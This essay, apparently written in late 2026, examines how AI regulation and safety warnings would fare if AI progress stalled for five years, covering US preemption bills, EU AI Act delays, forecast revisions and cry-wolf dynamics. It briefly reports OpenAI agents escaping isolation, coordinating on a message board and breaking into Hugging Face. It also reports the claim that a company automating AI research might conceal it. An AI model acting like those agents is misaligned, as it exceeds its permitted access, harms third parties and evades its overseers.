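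Proposals in Congress have since become milder. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, leading developers would have faced an audit every six months. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

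Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These make up most of what the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois require. But in November Trahan proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Democrats take over the House in January, so a sweeping override of state laws looks unlikely for now. A strict federal law also looks unlikely, because it would have to survive a presidential veto (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

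Even a fairly strong federal law could make a later rollback easier. If it replaced the state laws, opponents would have to defeat only one law instead of three or more, and a president who disliked it could stop enforcing it everywhere at once. A three-year override of state laws that began in January 2027 would expire in the middle of the example stall, when states might see little point in passing new rules or reviving old ones.

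### The EU's delay

The EU has delayed part of its AI Act, but not the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Parliament backed its own version in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, to give officials time to prepare the guidance and standards that companies needed. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the final text passed on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Szczepanski's *AI Omnibus* (2026) attributes the shift in votes to growing political divisions, particularly among French members.

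The amendment took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the old deadline. Companies that supply AI for uses such as hiring, credit and policing now have until December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026, and those that put AI into products such as medical devices have until 2028. The stated reason for the delay was practical, and the Commission also wanted to cut costs and make European companies more competitive. Slow AI progress was not among the main arguments.

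The same amendment banned AI "nudification" and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a general pause. A scenario in which the EU abandons all its AI rules at once would therefore need more explanation than one in which it postpones some and tightens others.

Cost, competition and party politics were enough to explain what happened in all of these cases. A stall would strengthen the same opponents by giving them a failed forecast to quote. It would also mean fewer shocks from new capabilities, which could remove one of the main things working against them. CSIS describes how the Trump administration became much more concerned about safety in April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities. In June, the administration set up a voluntary testing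 scheme and used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

### The case for rolling back

Frontier rules assume that more powerful models will bring new and larger dangers. If five years of effort produced no such models, a government would be right to question the need for the rules. Officials would know the existing models well by then, and could deal with fraud or faulty products under ordinary laws, which apply to models of any size. Newsom's objection would also be stronger than in 2024 if small models had caught up, because a law that covered only the largest models would regulate the wrong companies while falsely reassuring the public.

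Companies would also resent paying auditors to examine models that had barely changed, and legislators who had defended those audits might find it harder to get support for new rules later. Supporters of a rollback could add that repeal needn't be permanent, since a legislature could pass the old text again if progress resumed.

The last argument is the weakest, because legislatures are slow. California took 15 months after the veto of SB 1047 to bring a narrower law into effect, even though AI was advancing quickly and the governor wanted a law. If progress resumed and time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as they do now, they would grow about 18-fold in 15 months. If they doubled every seven months, as they did earlier, they would still more than quadruple.

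### The case for keeping dormant rules

A government could keep the cheap duties and suspend the expensive ones. Reporting is probably one of the cheap ones, since CSIS finds that the state bills that became law mostly required what companies were already doing. As an invented example, if ten developers each spent $1 million a year on reports and governments spent $2 million a year reading them, reporting would cost $60 million over a five-year stall. With a one-in-four chance of a restart, the duty would be worth keeping if early notice of the restart were worth more than $240 million.

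These duties also have supporters who don't rely on predictions of catastrophe. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Sinha doubts that AGI will arrive soon but still wants regulation, partly because he thinks it restrains unsustainable share prices. A stall would hardly affect his argument. However, he would rather regulate AI by what it does than by how it works, so he might not object to losing the computing-power thresholds.

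It is less certain how much the existing reports would reveal about a restart. New York's incident reports would mostly arrive too late, because developers only have to file them after something has gone badly wrong. The EU's system should give earlier notice, because developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Those summaries could reveal a breakthrough before the public saw it, but only if the company was large enough for the law to cover and assessed the risk honestly.

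Legislators could fill some of the gaps by requiring developers of any size to report any model that clearly outperformed the best models from before the stall. Such a report could automatically restart the suspended audits. The tests would be hard to choose because companies would have years to tune their models to any fixed set, which could cause false alarms. A company that wanted to avoid the audits might also not run the tests.

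## Whether a new warning would be heard if progress resumed

If fast AI progress resumed after a stall, somebody would have to notice and convince officials in time for them to act. Published scenarios offer little guidance on this, and in "The Plateau" policymakers overlook the breakthrough. But many people came to believe in 2025 that AI was stalling, and many of them changed their minds in 2026, so a scenario writer can take some dates and reactions from real events.

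### How long it takes to notice

A restart scenario needs dates for four events:

1. Progress speeds up inside a company.
2. The company's researchers realise that it is more than one lucky result.
3. Outsiders whom officials trust confirm it.
4. Officials use a power they already have, or pass a law.

Anthropic's speed-up suggests how long trusted outsiders can take to confirm that progress has accelerated. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the company's combined score on a set of tests rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, and published its assessment confirming the change on 5 November 2026, about 13 months after the speed-up began.

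Even then, a sceptic could have disputed the size and cause of the speed-up. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the score was rising between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before. METR concluded that growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but the public version of its report left out the evidence.

Forecasters had noticed some of this earlier. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents were improving faster than the team had expected. Its forecasts then changed little until METR's report prompted the jump to 2027. The size of the speed-up surprised Lifland and colleagues, because even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

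Mowshowitz thought people should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along. He asked whether people had really needed three people from METR to convince them. Apparently many had, understandably, because the companies profit from looking impressive.

Renewed progress would be easier to see in test scores after a stall, because people would expect less. Suppose evaluators take notice when scores are six points above the expected trend. If they expect a gain of 15 points a year, a model family that gains 29 takes about five months to reach that threshold. If they expect no gain, it takes two and a half months. But this only helps if someone is still running the tests after five flat years and the company gives them access to its internal models. Garrison Lovely argues in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to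 a Halt* that a company that automated AI research would have a powerful incentive to keep quiet about it.

### What a year of disbelief costs

The table shows how much METR's time horizons would grow while officials were deciding, at the pace of late 2026 and at the older, slower pace.

| Months of disbelief | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every seven months |
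|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 | 100-fold | 11-fold |

Whether a tenfold increase matters depends on how close the models already are to being dangerous. Suppose progress resumes with models that can handle 27-hour tasks, and that models would become dangerous once they could handle 2,000-hour tasks, about a working year. Getting there would take a little over six doublings, or about 22 months at the faster rate and 44 at the slower one. The 2,000-hour threshold is invented, and time horizon is at best a rough guide to danger.

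California took 15 months to get from a vetoed bill to a narrower law in force. If officials spent a year in disbelief and then took as long as California, their law would take effect almost five months too late at the faster rate, but with more than a year to spare at the slower rate. If the disbelief lasted only six months, the law would take effect with about six weeks to spare even at the faster rate.

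The next table applies this to the example stall, with progress resuming in January 2032. The 13- and 15-month delays come from the real cases above, and the shorter ones are guesses about what a surviving team could achieve.

| | A small government team survived | Nobody kept watch |
|---|---|---|
| Company researchers are sure | April 2032 | April 2032 |
| Outsiders confirm it | July 2032 | February 2033 |
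| Government acts | October 2032, using existing powers | May 2034, under a new law |
| Growth in horizons by then, at 3.6 months | About 6-fold | About 220-fold |
| Growth in horizons by then, at seven months | About 2.4-fold | 16-fold |

A steady restart is only one possibility. If a new architecture took the first new model straight past the danger level, even a month's delay would be too long, but if horizons doubled only every two years, officials would have time to argue. A writer should choose the speed of the restart before choosing the reaction to it, because that speed can determine whether a slow government looks prudent or fatally slow.

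### What would count as proof, and from whom

During a long stall, companies short of money would probably announce several breakthroughs that came to nothing. If an official has heard ten such announcements, a common rule of thumb, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, puts the chance that the eleventh is real at one in 12. Suppose nine out of ten real breakthroughs would pass a certain test, but only one in ten false ones would. If the new model passes, the chance of a real restart rises to about 45%. Passing a second, independent test with the same accuracy would raise it to 88%.

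At 45%, it would be reasonable to send evaluators to the company and demand its records, but perhaps not yet to restrict what it sells. The second test adds this much only if it is independent of the first. If both use questions the company has trained its models on for years, the official learns hardly anything from the second.

Officials may also look to the wrong people for advice. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

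The ranking of forecasters by accuracy depends on the period, since Epoch AI found that forecasters had overestimated AI progress in 2025, though it saw little reason for them to change their views much. After a five-year stall, the ranking would probably be reversed. Company leaders would have the worst record, because they would presumably have promised a breakthrough every year, and people who had expected none would look wise. Officials would then rely on the forecasters least likely to notice if progress resumed.

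An independent evaluator like METR would be in a better position to be heard, because it reports measurements and would have spent the stall reporting little progress. But it would need funding through five years of dull results to build that record.

### The disappointment of August 2025

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model made him feel useless by comparison. *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (Newport, 2025) describes GPT-5 as better than its predecessors in some ways and worse in others. Within days of the release, more than 4,000 users signed a petition to get an older model back. The Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

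Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from what people compared it with. Lovely points out that they compared it with rival models a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much more primitive technology. By METR's measure, GPT-4 could handle five-minute tasks and GPT-5 could handle tasks of two hours and 17 minutes, a doubling about every six months, which is slightly faster than the long-run trend. The name added to the disappointment. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argues that OpenAI had taught people to expect a much bigger model with each new number, then used a new number for a refinement.

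Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", a widely quoted line that was less careful than his full argument. He supported the claim by noting that the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking each other, and different models were good at different things, according to the text reposted in *David Sacks is correct* (2025) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He acknowledged strong progress, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him as saying that the situation could change.

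Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, was less careful and wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". It had not been proven wrong, because even *AI 2027*, the scenario critics had most in mind, did not have AI take over AI research until 2027. If officials could treat the matter as settled after one disappointing product, they would be unlikely to wait for the forecast date to pass in a real stall.

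The mood spread quickly. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate in Washington, was struck by how widely people there were already discussing what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed, though he didn't think it had. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman wrote in January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but was saying by August that the term wasn't useful. Sacks kept up his criticism, and Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that he had likened calls for more safety measures to giving up the AI race.

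The mood's effect on policy is harder to show. Lovely connects the mood with President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, but Nvidia had said in July, before the GPT-5 launch, that the government would allow the sales. SB 53 was already close to passing when GPT-5 came out, and the mood evidently did not stop it, since Governor Newsom signed it less than eight weeks after the launch.

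### Longer forecasts and undeterred advocates

Some prominent forecasters also began to expect dangerous AI later. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved later by about two years between April and November 2025. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly for technical reasons. For instance, the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

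Newspapers treated the change as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project complained that several articles had exaggerated the change by comparing the year it had previously considered most likely with its new median. Advocates who honestly revise a forecast during a stall will probably get similar headlines and little credit.

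For his December 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or promote AI safety. Most had pushed their timelines back slightly. As he reports in Obsolete, they were partly relieved, and one, the researcher Jeffrey Ladish, said, "Thank God we have more time". They also worried that politicians were overreacting to a few disappointing months. Kokotajlo thought AI policy was getting worse and called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest".

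The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the case for safety "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that even if AGI were up to 30 years away, many more people should be working on it. She noted that most estimates of the time until AGI had shrunk from many decades to between a few years and 20.

Their answers were mostly sound, and Russell's would hold in a real stall. But other advocates have since made his answer harder to use. In a November 2026 post, Lifland and colleagues called for a pause because they thought a superhuman AI researcher was probably coming in 2027, so their argument was largely about imminence. If a stall followed, critics could quote that post against anyone who repeated Russell's answer.

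### The return of alarm in 2026

The Trump administration changed course before most of the public alarm began. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

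In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

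Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September reached a much wider public. The conservative website Townhall reported his warning in *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (Charles, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Evan Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same month. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed his call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

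Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, but hardly anyone would have expected it a year earlier, when White House advisers were saying the argument was over.

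METR's report on Anthropic then provided a new reason for alarm. Within two weeks, Defense One, which covers the US military, told readers that superintelligent AI might arrive in 2027 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

About ten months passed between Sacks's post and the June order, which is encouragingly short. But a government can evidently take a danger seriously without forgiving the people who predicted it. This one didn't concede that the people it had called doomers had been right. When Amodei published a more detailed plan in November, with mandatory outside testing and government power to block risky training, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", so the accusation was now self-interest rather than error.

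Democratic Senator Jon Ossoff likewise used his victory speech in November to attack technology leaders who build bunkers for themselves while warning that their own products could cause human extinction, Nextgov reports. He repeated the warning but portrayed the people who gave it as villains. Politicians could quite realistically accept the danger and still refuse to listen to advocates about what to do.

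Polls would help to separate these effects only if they had used the same question before August 2025, during the disappointment and after the incidents of 2026. Isolated figures, such as the 89% support for regulation among the British public that campaigners often quote, can't show whether opinion fell and recovered.

### The accusation survives

Critics kept accusing advocates of crying wolf while AI was advancing faster than ever. The bluntest was Jones (2026) in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, which the British campaign group Pull the Plug published in October. Jones writes that technology leaders have spent years announcing mass job losses, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and that "none of that has come to pass". He also cites Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would disappear within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse and Musk's forecast of a man on Mars.

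Most of Jones's specific examples are promises about products, so they are weak evidence about warnings of catastrophe. But anyone who distrusts the industry can count its broken promises among the advocates' failures, particularly when some of the advocates work there. Jones still wants regulation and thinks AI that builds bioweapons or attacks infrastructure would be a serious threat. He complains that exaggeration makes people doubt the real dangers. After a stall, people like him could be useful allies for advocates willing to tolerate their insults.

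The introduction to science writer Philip Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but thinks Hubinger's figure was "plucked out of thin air". He would rather see urgent laws on fraud, deepfakes and the other harms AI already causes.

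In September, Gary Marcus, who shares some of the advocates' concerns, defended Coxon against smears in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) and said Coxon's posts were good evidence of what people at the companies believe. But he argued that a decade of doom talk had mainly made those companies richer, since every new warning persuaded investors to put in billions more. He also said he had never seen a convincing explanation of how a superintelligent machine would kill every human. Months earlier, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he had complained that predictions of doom were drowning out calmer ones.

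A stall would strengthen part of Marcus's case. If frightened and excited investors had put money into AI and it produced nothing new for five years, he could say the advocates had helped inflate the bubble as well as getting the timing wrong. His point about the missing explanation would be no stronger or weaker, because a stall provides no evidence about what a superintelligent machine could do.

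Critics also have better records than they used to. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), on the website *Boys Who Cried AI*, lists forecasts going back to 1958, lets readers filter them by decade, and marks each as falsified or still open. If progress stalled, someone would only have to relabel open forecasts as falsified, and a journalist who heard a new warning in 2032 could find the old ones in a minute.

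Some audiences found the subject funny even in November 2026, when the alarm was close to its height. Wennerberg describes asking, at a book talk by a left-wing technology critic, why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other, and says the audience laughed. These people already opposed the AI industry, so even natural supporters might not take a new warning seriously.

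### What persuaded people

The order of events suggests that incidents and demonstrations did more than the advocates' arguments to get the warnings heard. Mythos came before the executive order, and the Hugging Face break-in came before the letter, the September calls and the bill. Ball points out in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that Coxon and Hubinger said nothing new. Nick Bostrom had made the argument in a 2014 book, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had made it in another only a year before. Ball suggests that Coxon's posts may have had such an impact because they were a final straw for people already uneasy about AI.

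People can disagree about what an incident shows, though. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the hacking by OpenAI's model. Ball reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell drew a different lesson from it. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and its staff could have switched it off at any time. In her view, the company simply had poor security. Both accounts fit the basic facts, so advocates still had to persuade people of their interpretation.

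Coxon may also have benefited from being unknown. He was 27 and had no published forecasts for critics to use against him. Opponents attacked his motives instead, and Marcus describes attempts to portray him as a Democratic operative. After a stall, the most effective person to announce that progress has resumed might be a young engineer who was unknown in 2026. Veteran advocates would be wise to help such a person without insisting on speaking first.

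### What a stall of five years would change

The events of 2025 and 2026 are a weak test of what would happen after a real stall. Progress never stopped in 2025 and METR's chart kept rising, so advocates could answer Sacks with evidence within days. In a real stall, the chart would be flat and Sacks would be right about the pace.

The disappointment was also short. Many of the officials who dismissed the warnings in August 2025 were still in government when Mythos appeared, so the same people could change their minds. By January 2032, after national elections in both the United States and Britain, most of the officials who dealt with Mythos would have left. Their successors might know only that there was once a panic about AI. But they would not have voted for anything they now regretted, which may make it easier for them to listen.

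Incidents might become less convincing as warnings. Existing agents can already hack companies, and criminals would have five years to use them. By 2032, another break-in by AI agents could seem as ordinary as ransomware. Only a new kind of incident would then suggest that progress had resumed, and someone would need to know the earlier kinds well enough to recognize it as new.

GPT-5 disappointed people partly because they compared it with models a few months old. After a stall, they would compare the first new model with one they had been using for five years, so even a moderate improvement might astonish them, as GPT-4 did in 2023. This may be the best reason to think the public would notice a restart quickly, provided the company released the model instead of using it internally.

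Much would also depend on which staff had stayed. METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic, even with experienced evaluators and the company's cooperation. An institute that had lost its technical staff would first have to hire people, obtain security clearances and negotiate access, which could easily take most of a year. The remaining staff might also hesitate to issue a warning, as the World Health Organization may have done over Ebola. A director who had spent five years defending the budget would have obvious reasons to wait for one more test.

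Legal powers that were not written for AI safety might last longest. Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026, would survive a stall because the government needs them for weapons and computer chips. The government could use them within days to stop a company from offering a new model to foreigners. They would probably do little about a model that a company used only inside the United States, where progress might well resume. The EU's power to apply its stricter duties to a model below the computing threshold would be more useful, if the AI Act had survived and the staff who enforce it had not moved to other work.

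Without better information, a scenario writer could assume that outsiders take six to 18 months to confirm that AI progress has resumed, and that officials take another three to 15 months to act. The short ends of these ranges fit a restart that begins with a startling public product or an obvious accident, in a country that has kept its evaluators. The long ends fit one that begins inside a company, with slightly better scores on tests that most people stopped following years before.

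## How to warn now without depending on fast progress

If AI progress stalled, critics in 2031 would quote what advocates and ministers are saying in 2026, so the best time to prepare for a stall is before it starts. Most of the precautions are easy to take, but some make a warning less forceful, which matters a great deal if progress doesn't stall.

### Blunt about the danger, open about the date

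Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2023 essay advised advocates to make clear that nobody knows when AI capable of causing extinction will arrive, and that it may well take more than a decade. His reasons for acting anyway don't depend on the pace of progress. Such AI might come sooner, choices made today will have lasting consequences, and the problems need far more work than they have been getting. He also told advocates not to gloat about winning the public debate, because they might lose it within five years. He suggested they think about how to help politicians who might later be embarrassed by having publicly supported them.

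He wanted advocates to work with researchers who focus on present harms, since both groups support outside testing of models, licensing, liability and oversight of powerful companies. Fraud and deepfakes would continue in a stall, so these policies would still have supporters. Present harms can also get politicians interested in larger ones. Leticia García Martínez, who briefs British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, found that sexualised deepfakes led some of them to ask whether existing law was adequate. But the alliance could win rules on deepfakes and then lose interest in catastrophes, particularly if its members always thought talk of extinction was a distraction.

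The essayist who investigated whether advocates had cried wolf also wanted them to emphasise uncertainty. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that hedged language sounds natural to researchers but rarely produces urgent political action. The reader also thought that overconfidence would damage advocates' credibility only with technical experts, not with the public or officials. That second claim is doubtful, because officials keep the memos they receive and can later compare them with what happened.

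*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) makes a better case for bluntness. Soares thinks SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed, suffered because its supporters asked for little more than annual safety reports. In his view, politicians assumed that people who really expected everyone to die would have asked for more, so they took the bill for an attempt to protect big companies from competition. A friend of his who had helped draft the bill thought it was slightly too controversial and needed watering down further. One veto isn't enough to tell which of them was right.

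Soares also reports reactions to the very blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised it privately would do so in public.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an advocate can be blunt about how bad the danger is and uncertain about when it will come. ControlAI's British campaign statement, for example, uses the word "extinction" in its first sentence and gives no date. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that parliamentary staff and MPs who saw it early on said nobody would sign anything with that word in it. By February 2026, after she had given 140 introductory briefings, more than 100 parliamentarians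 had signed. Fortune (2026) put the number at more than 125 in July. García Martínez found the first ten signatures the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50 the supporters began recruiting one another. She also recommends that advocates say how certain they are of each claim, because politicians meet confident people all day and have learned to distrust them.

A politician gives up little by signing a statement, however. ControlAI has also drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The signatures show that undated warnings can get politicians' attention, but they don't yet show that such warnings can change the law.

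Probabilities can also sound urgent. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compared a one-in-ten risk from AI to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft had the same odds of catastrophe. People outside the AI companies increasingly heard such figures as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment. Much smaller figures may backfire. One reader told Soares that people have learned to ignore anyone who says a danger deserves attention even if it is very unlikely, and Soares agreed that arguing this way does damage.

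One experiment suggests that warnings should include both a number and a recommendation. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. The table shows how often students paid when paying was the better choice.

| Information students received | Protection cost 75 tokens | Protection cost 25 tokens |
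|---|---|---|
| Only the long-run average risk | 22% | 70% |
| The probability in each round | 88% | 78% |
| A flat recommendation | 62% | 87% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

Advice without a probability worked best for cheap protection and much worse for expensive protection, partly because false alarms damaged it more. Giving both the advice and the probability was never best but always came close. In a second study, explaining how the advisers had reached their recommendation was a poor substitute for giving the probability. The game is only a rough guide to AI, because the expensive protection was worth buying only when the risk exceeded 75%, and hardly any advocate gives a figure that high for the next few years. At lower risks, seeing the probability can make people less likely to act, as LeClerc found with road salt.

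### How many false alarms are worth it

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of AI, thinks people are too afraid of crying wolf. If losing the flock to a wolf is 100 times as bad as the villagers turning out for nothing, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to prevent one attack. By this reasoning, advocates who have raised one or two false alarms have nothing to be ashamed of.

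The sum holds only if the villagers keep coming. If each false alarm cuts the response to the next one by 5%, about 60% of the original response (0.95<sup>10</sup>) is left after ten false alarms. After 99, less than 1% is left, which is too little to save the sheep.

To see how this changes the answer, suppose the village loses 1 unit from a full turnout and 100 from an attack. If half the villagers come, the village loses half a unit from the turnout and saves half the sheep. The table shows the village's net gain from a series of false alarms followed by a real one, compared with never raising the alarm.

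| False alarms before the wolf | Share of villagers still responding | Net gain if everyone always came | Net gain with the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 60% | 89 | 51 |
| 20 | 36% | 79 | 23 |
| 34 | 17% | 65 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.6% | 0 | −19 |

The maximum number of false alarms worth raising falls from 99 to 34. Ten false alarms now use up almost half the value of the warning system, instead of a tenth. The 5% decline per false alarm is an invented figure, and field studies disagree about whether there is any decline at all. The limit would be 68 with a 1% decline and 22 with a 10% decline.

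Treating extinction as far more than 100 times as bad as a false alarm raises the number of acceptable false alarms less than one would expect. If extinction is 10,000 times as bad, Grace's rule allows 9,999 false alarms. But if each one loses 5% of the remaining listeners, the limit is only 121, because by then almost nobody is listening. Keeping people's attention therefore matters even more when the stakes are very high.

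The simple sum also assumes that everyone in the village has the same stakes. As a reader pointed out to Grace, the shepherd may have 100 times as much to lose from a wolf as from a false alarm, while the neighbours have only ten times as much. The neighbours should then stop coming once fewer than one alarm in ten is real, even if it still makes sense for the shepherd to raise them. AI companies are like the neighbours, since they would pay to comply with most frontier rules but suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

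*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) calculates how sure a forecaster should be before issuing a warning if false alarms make people less likely to listen. When the harm is 100 times the cost of acting, the usual threshold is 1%. In the most favourable case the paper examines, raising the threshold to about 30% cut the total expected cost by more than half. That case assumes fairly tolerant listeners and a hazard for which confident forecasts are common. If confident forecasts are rare and listeners are very intolerant, raising the threshold saves less than 5%. AI catastrophe looks more like the second case, and an advocate who waited to be 30% sure might never issue a warning.

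They also point out that a forecaster who publishes probabilities doesn't need to distort them to allow for other people's impatience. AI forecasters could therefore publish estimates as often as they like, while advocates save calls for emergency action for a few occasions, such as a new kind of incident. However, newspapers may report every new estimate as an alarm.

Repeated warnings do not necessarily destroy credibility, though. Another Forum reader noted that people have taken campaigners against nuclear war seriously since the 1960s, although no such war has happened. But nuclear weapons already existed, whereas AI risk advocates would be warning about systems that nobody had managed to build if progress stalled.

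### Whether to go quiet

If the AI bubble bursts, Leicht recommends deliberately doing nothing. People whose reputations rest on aggressive forecasts should "go into hiding a little bit" and return when interest in AI revives. He thinks every appearance in the meantime would remind officials of what they used to say. He particularly opposes pedantic defences, such as insisting that one predicted only some technical trend and never said the bubble wouldn't burst. He thinks it would be a mistake to keep saying this in public, even if it is true.

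He also thought, in August 2025, that it was already too late to hedge, because few officials had noticed the qualifications in the famous forecasts and sceptics would treat any new ones as a sign that believers were losing their nerve. The headlines about Daniel Kokotajlo's revised forecast later that year suggest he was right.

If advocates go silent when their predictions fail, the critics' account will be the only one. A journalist in 2029 would find an archive of failed predictions and nobody willing to discuss it. Yarrow Bouchard, in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, wants people to confront their errors openly. She notes that the AGI forecast on the prediction site Metaculus slipped from 2030 to 2033 within a year. One such adjustment may be reasonable, but she thinks repeated ones should prompt people to rethink the whole argument.

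Research on other hazards supports explaining a false alarm at least once. The UCL Warning Research Centre advises that if people understand why a false alarm happened, their response to the next warning usually doesn't fall. If an explanation cut the drop in response per false alarm from 5% to 2%, 82% of the response would remain after ten false alarms instead of 60%. The 2% is invented, but it illustrates how a good explanation could help more than staying tactfully silent for several years.

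Advocates are answering critics now, while progress is fast. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) responds to the claim that companies invented the danger to raise their share prices. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. He adds that many company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. A stall wouldn't weaken this argument much, because it is about the motives behind the warnings and doesn't depend on when the danger arrives.

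Leicht was also planning for a market crash, after which the silence would end soon, when new models came out. In a scaling stall, the silence might last five years. The head of a safety institute can't stay silent that long, because someone has to defend its budget. A sensible compromise is for forecasters to publish, within a few months, one plain account of what they got wrong, answer questions when asked, and otherwise leave public comment to people who never predicted a date.

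### Rules triggered by what models can do

A rule that takes effect when a model reaches some ability doesn't become wrong if the ability arrives late. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how a company or regulator can name a "tripwire" capability, such as giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, and agree in advance on the safeguards that must be in place once a model has it. Developers avoid the expense of those safeguards on models without the capability. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six such capabilities.

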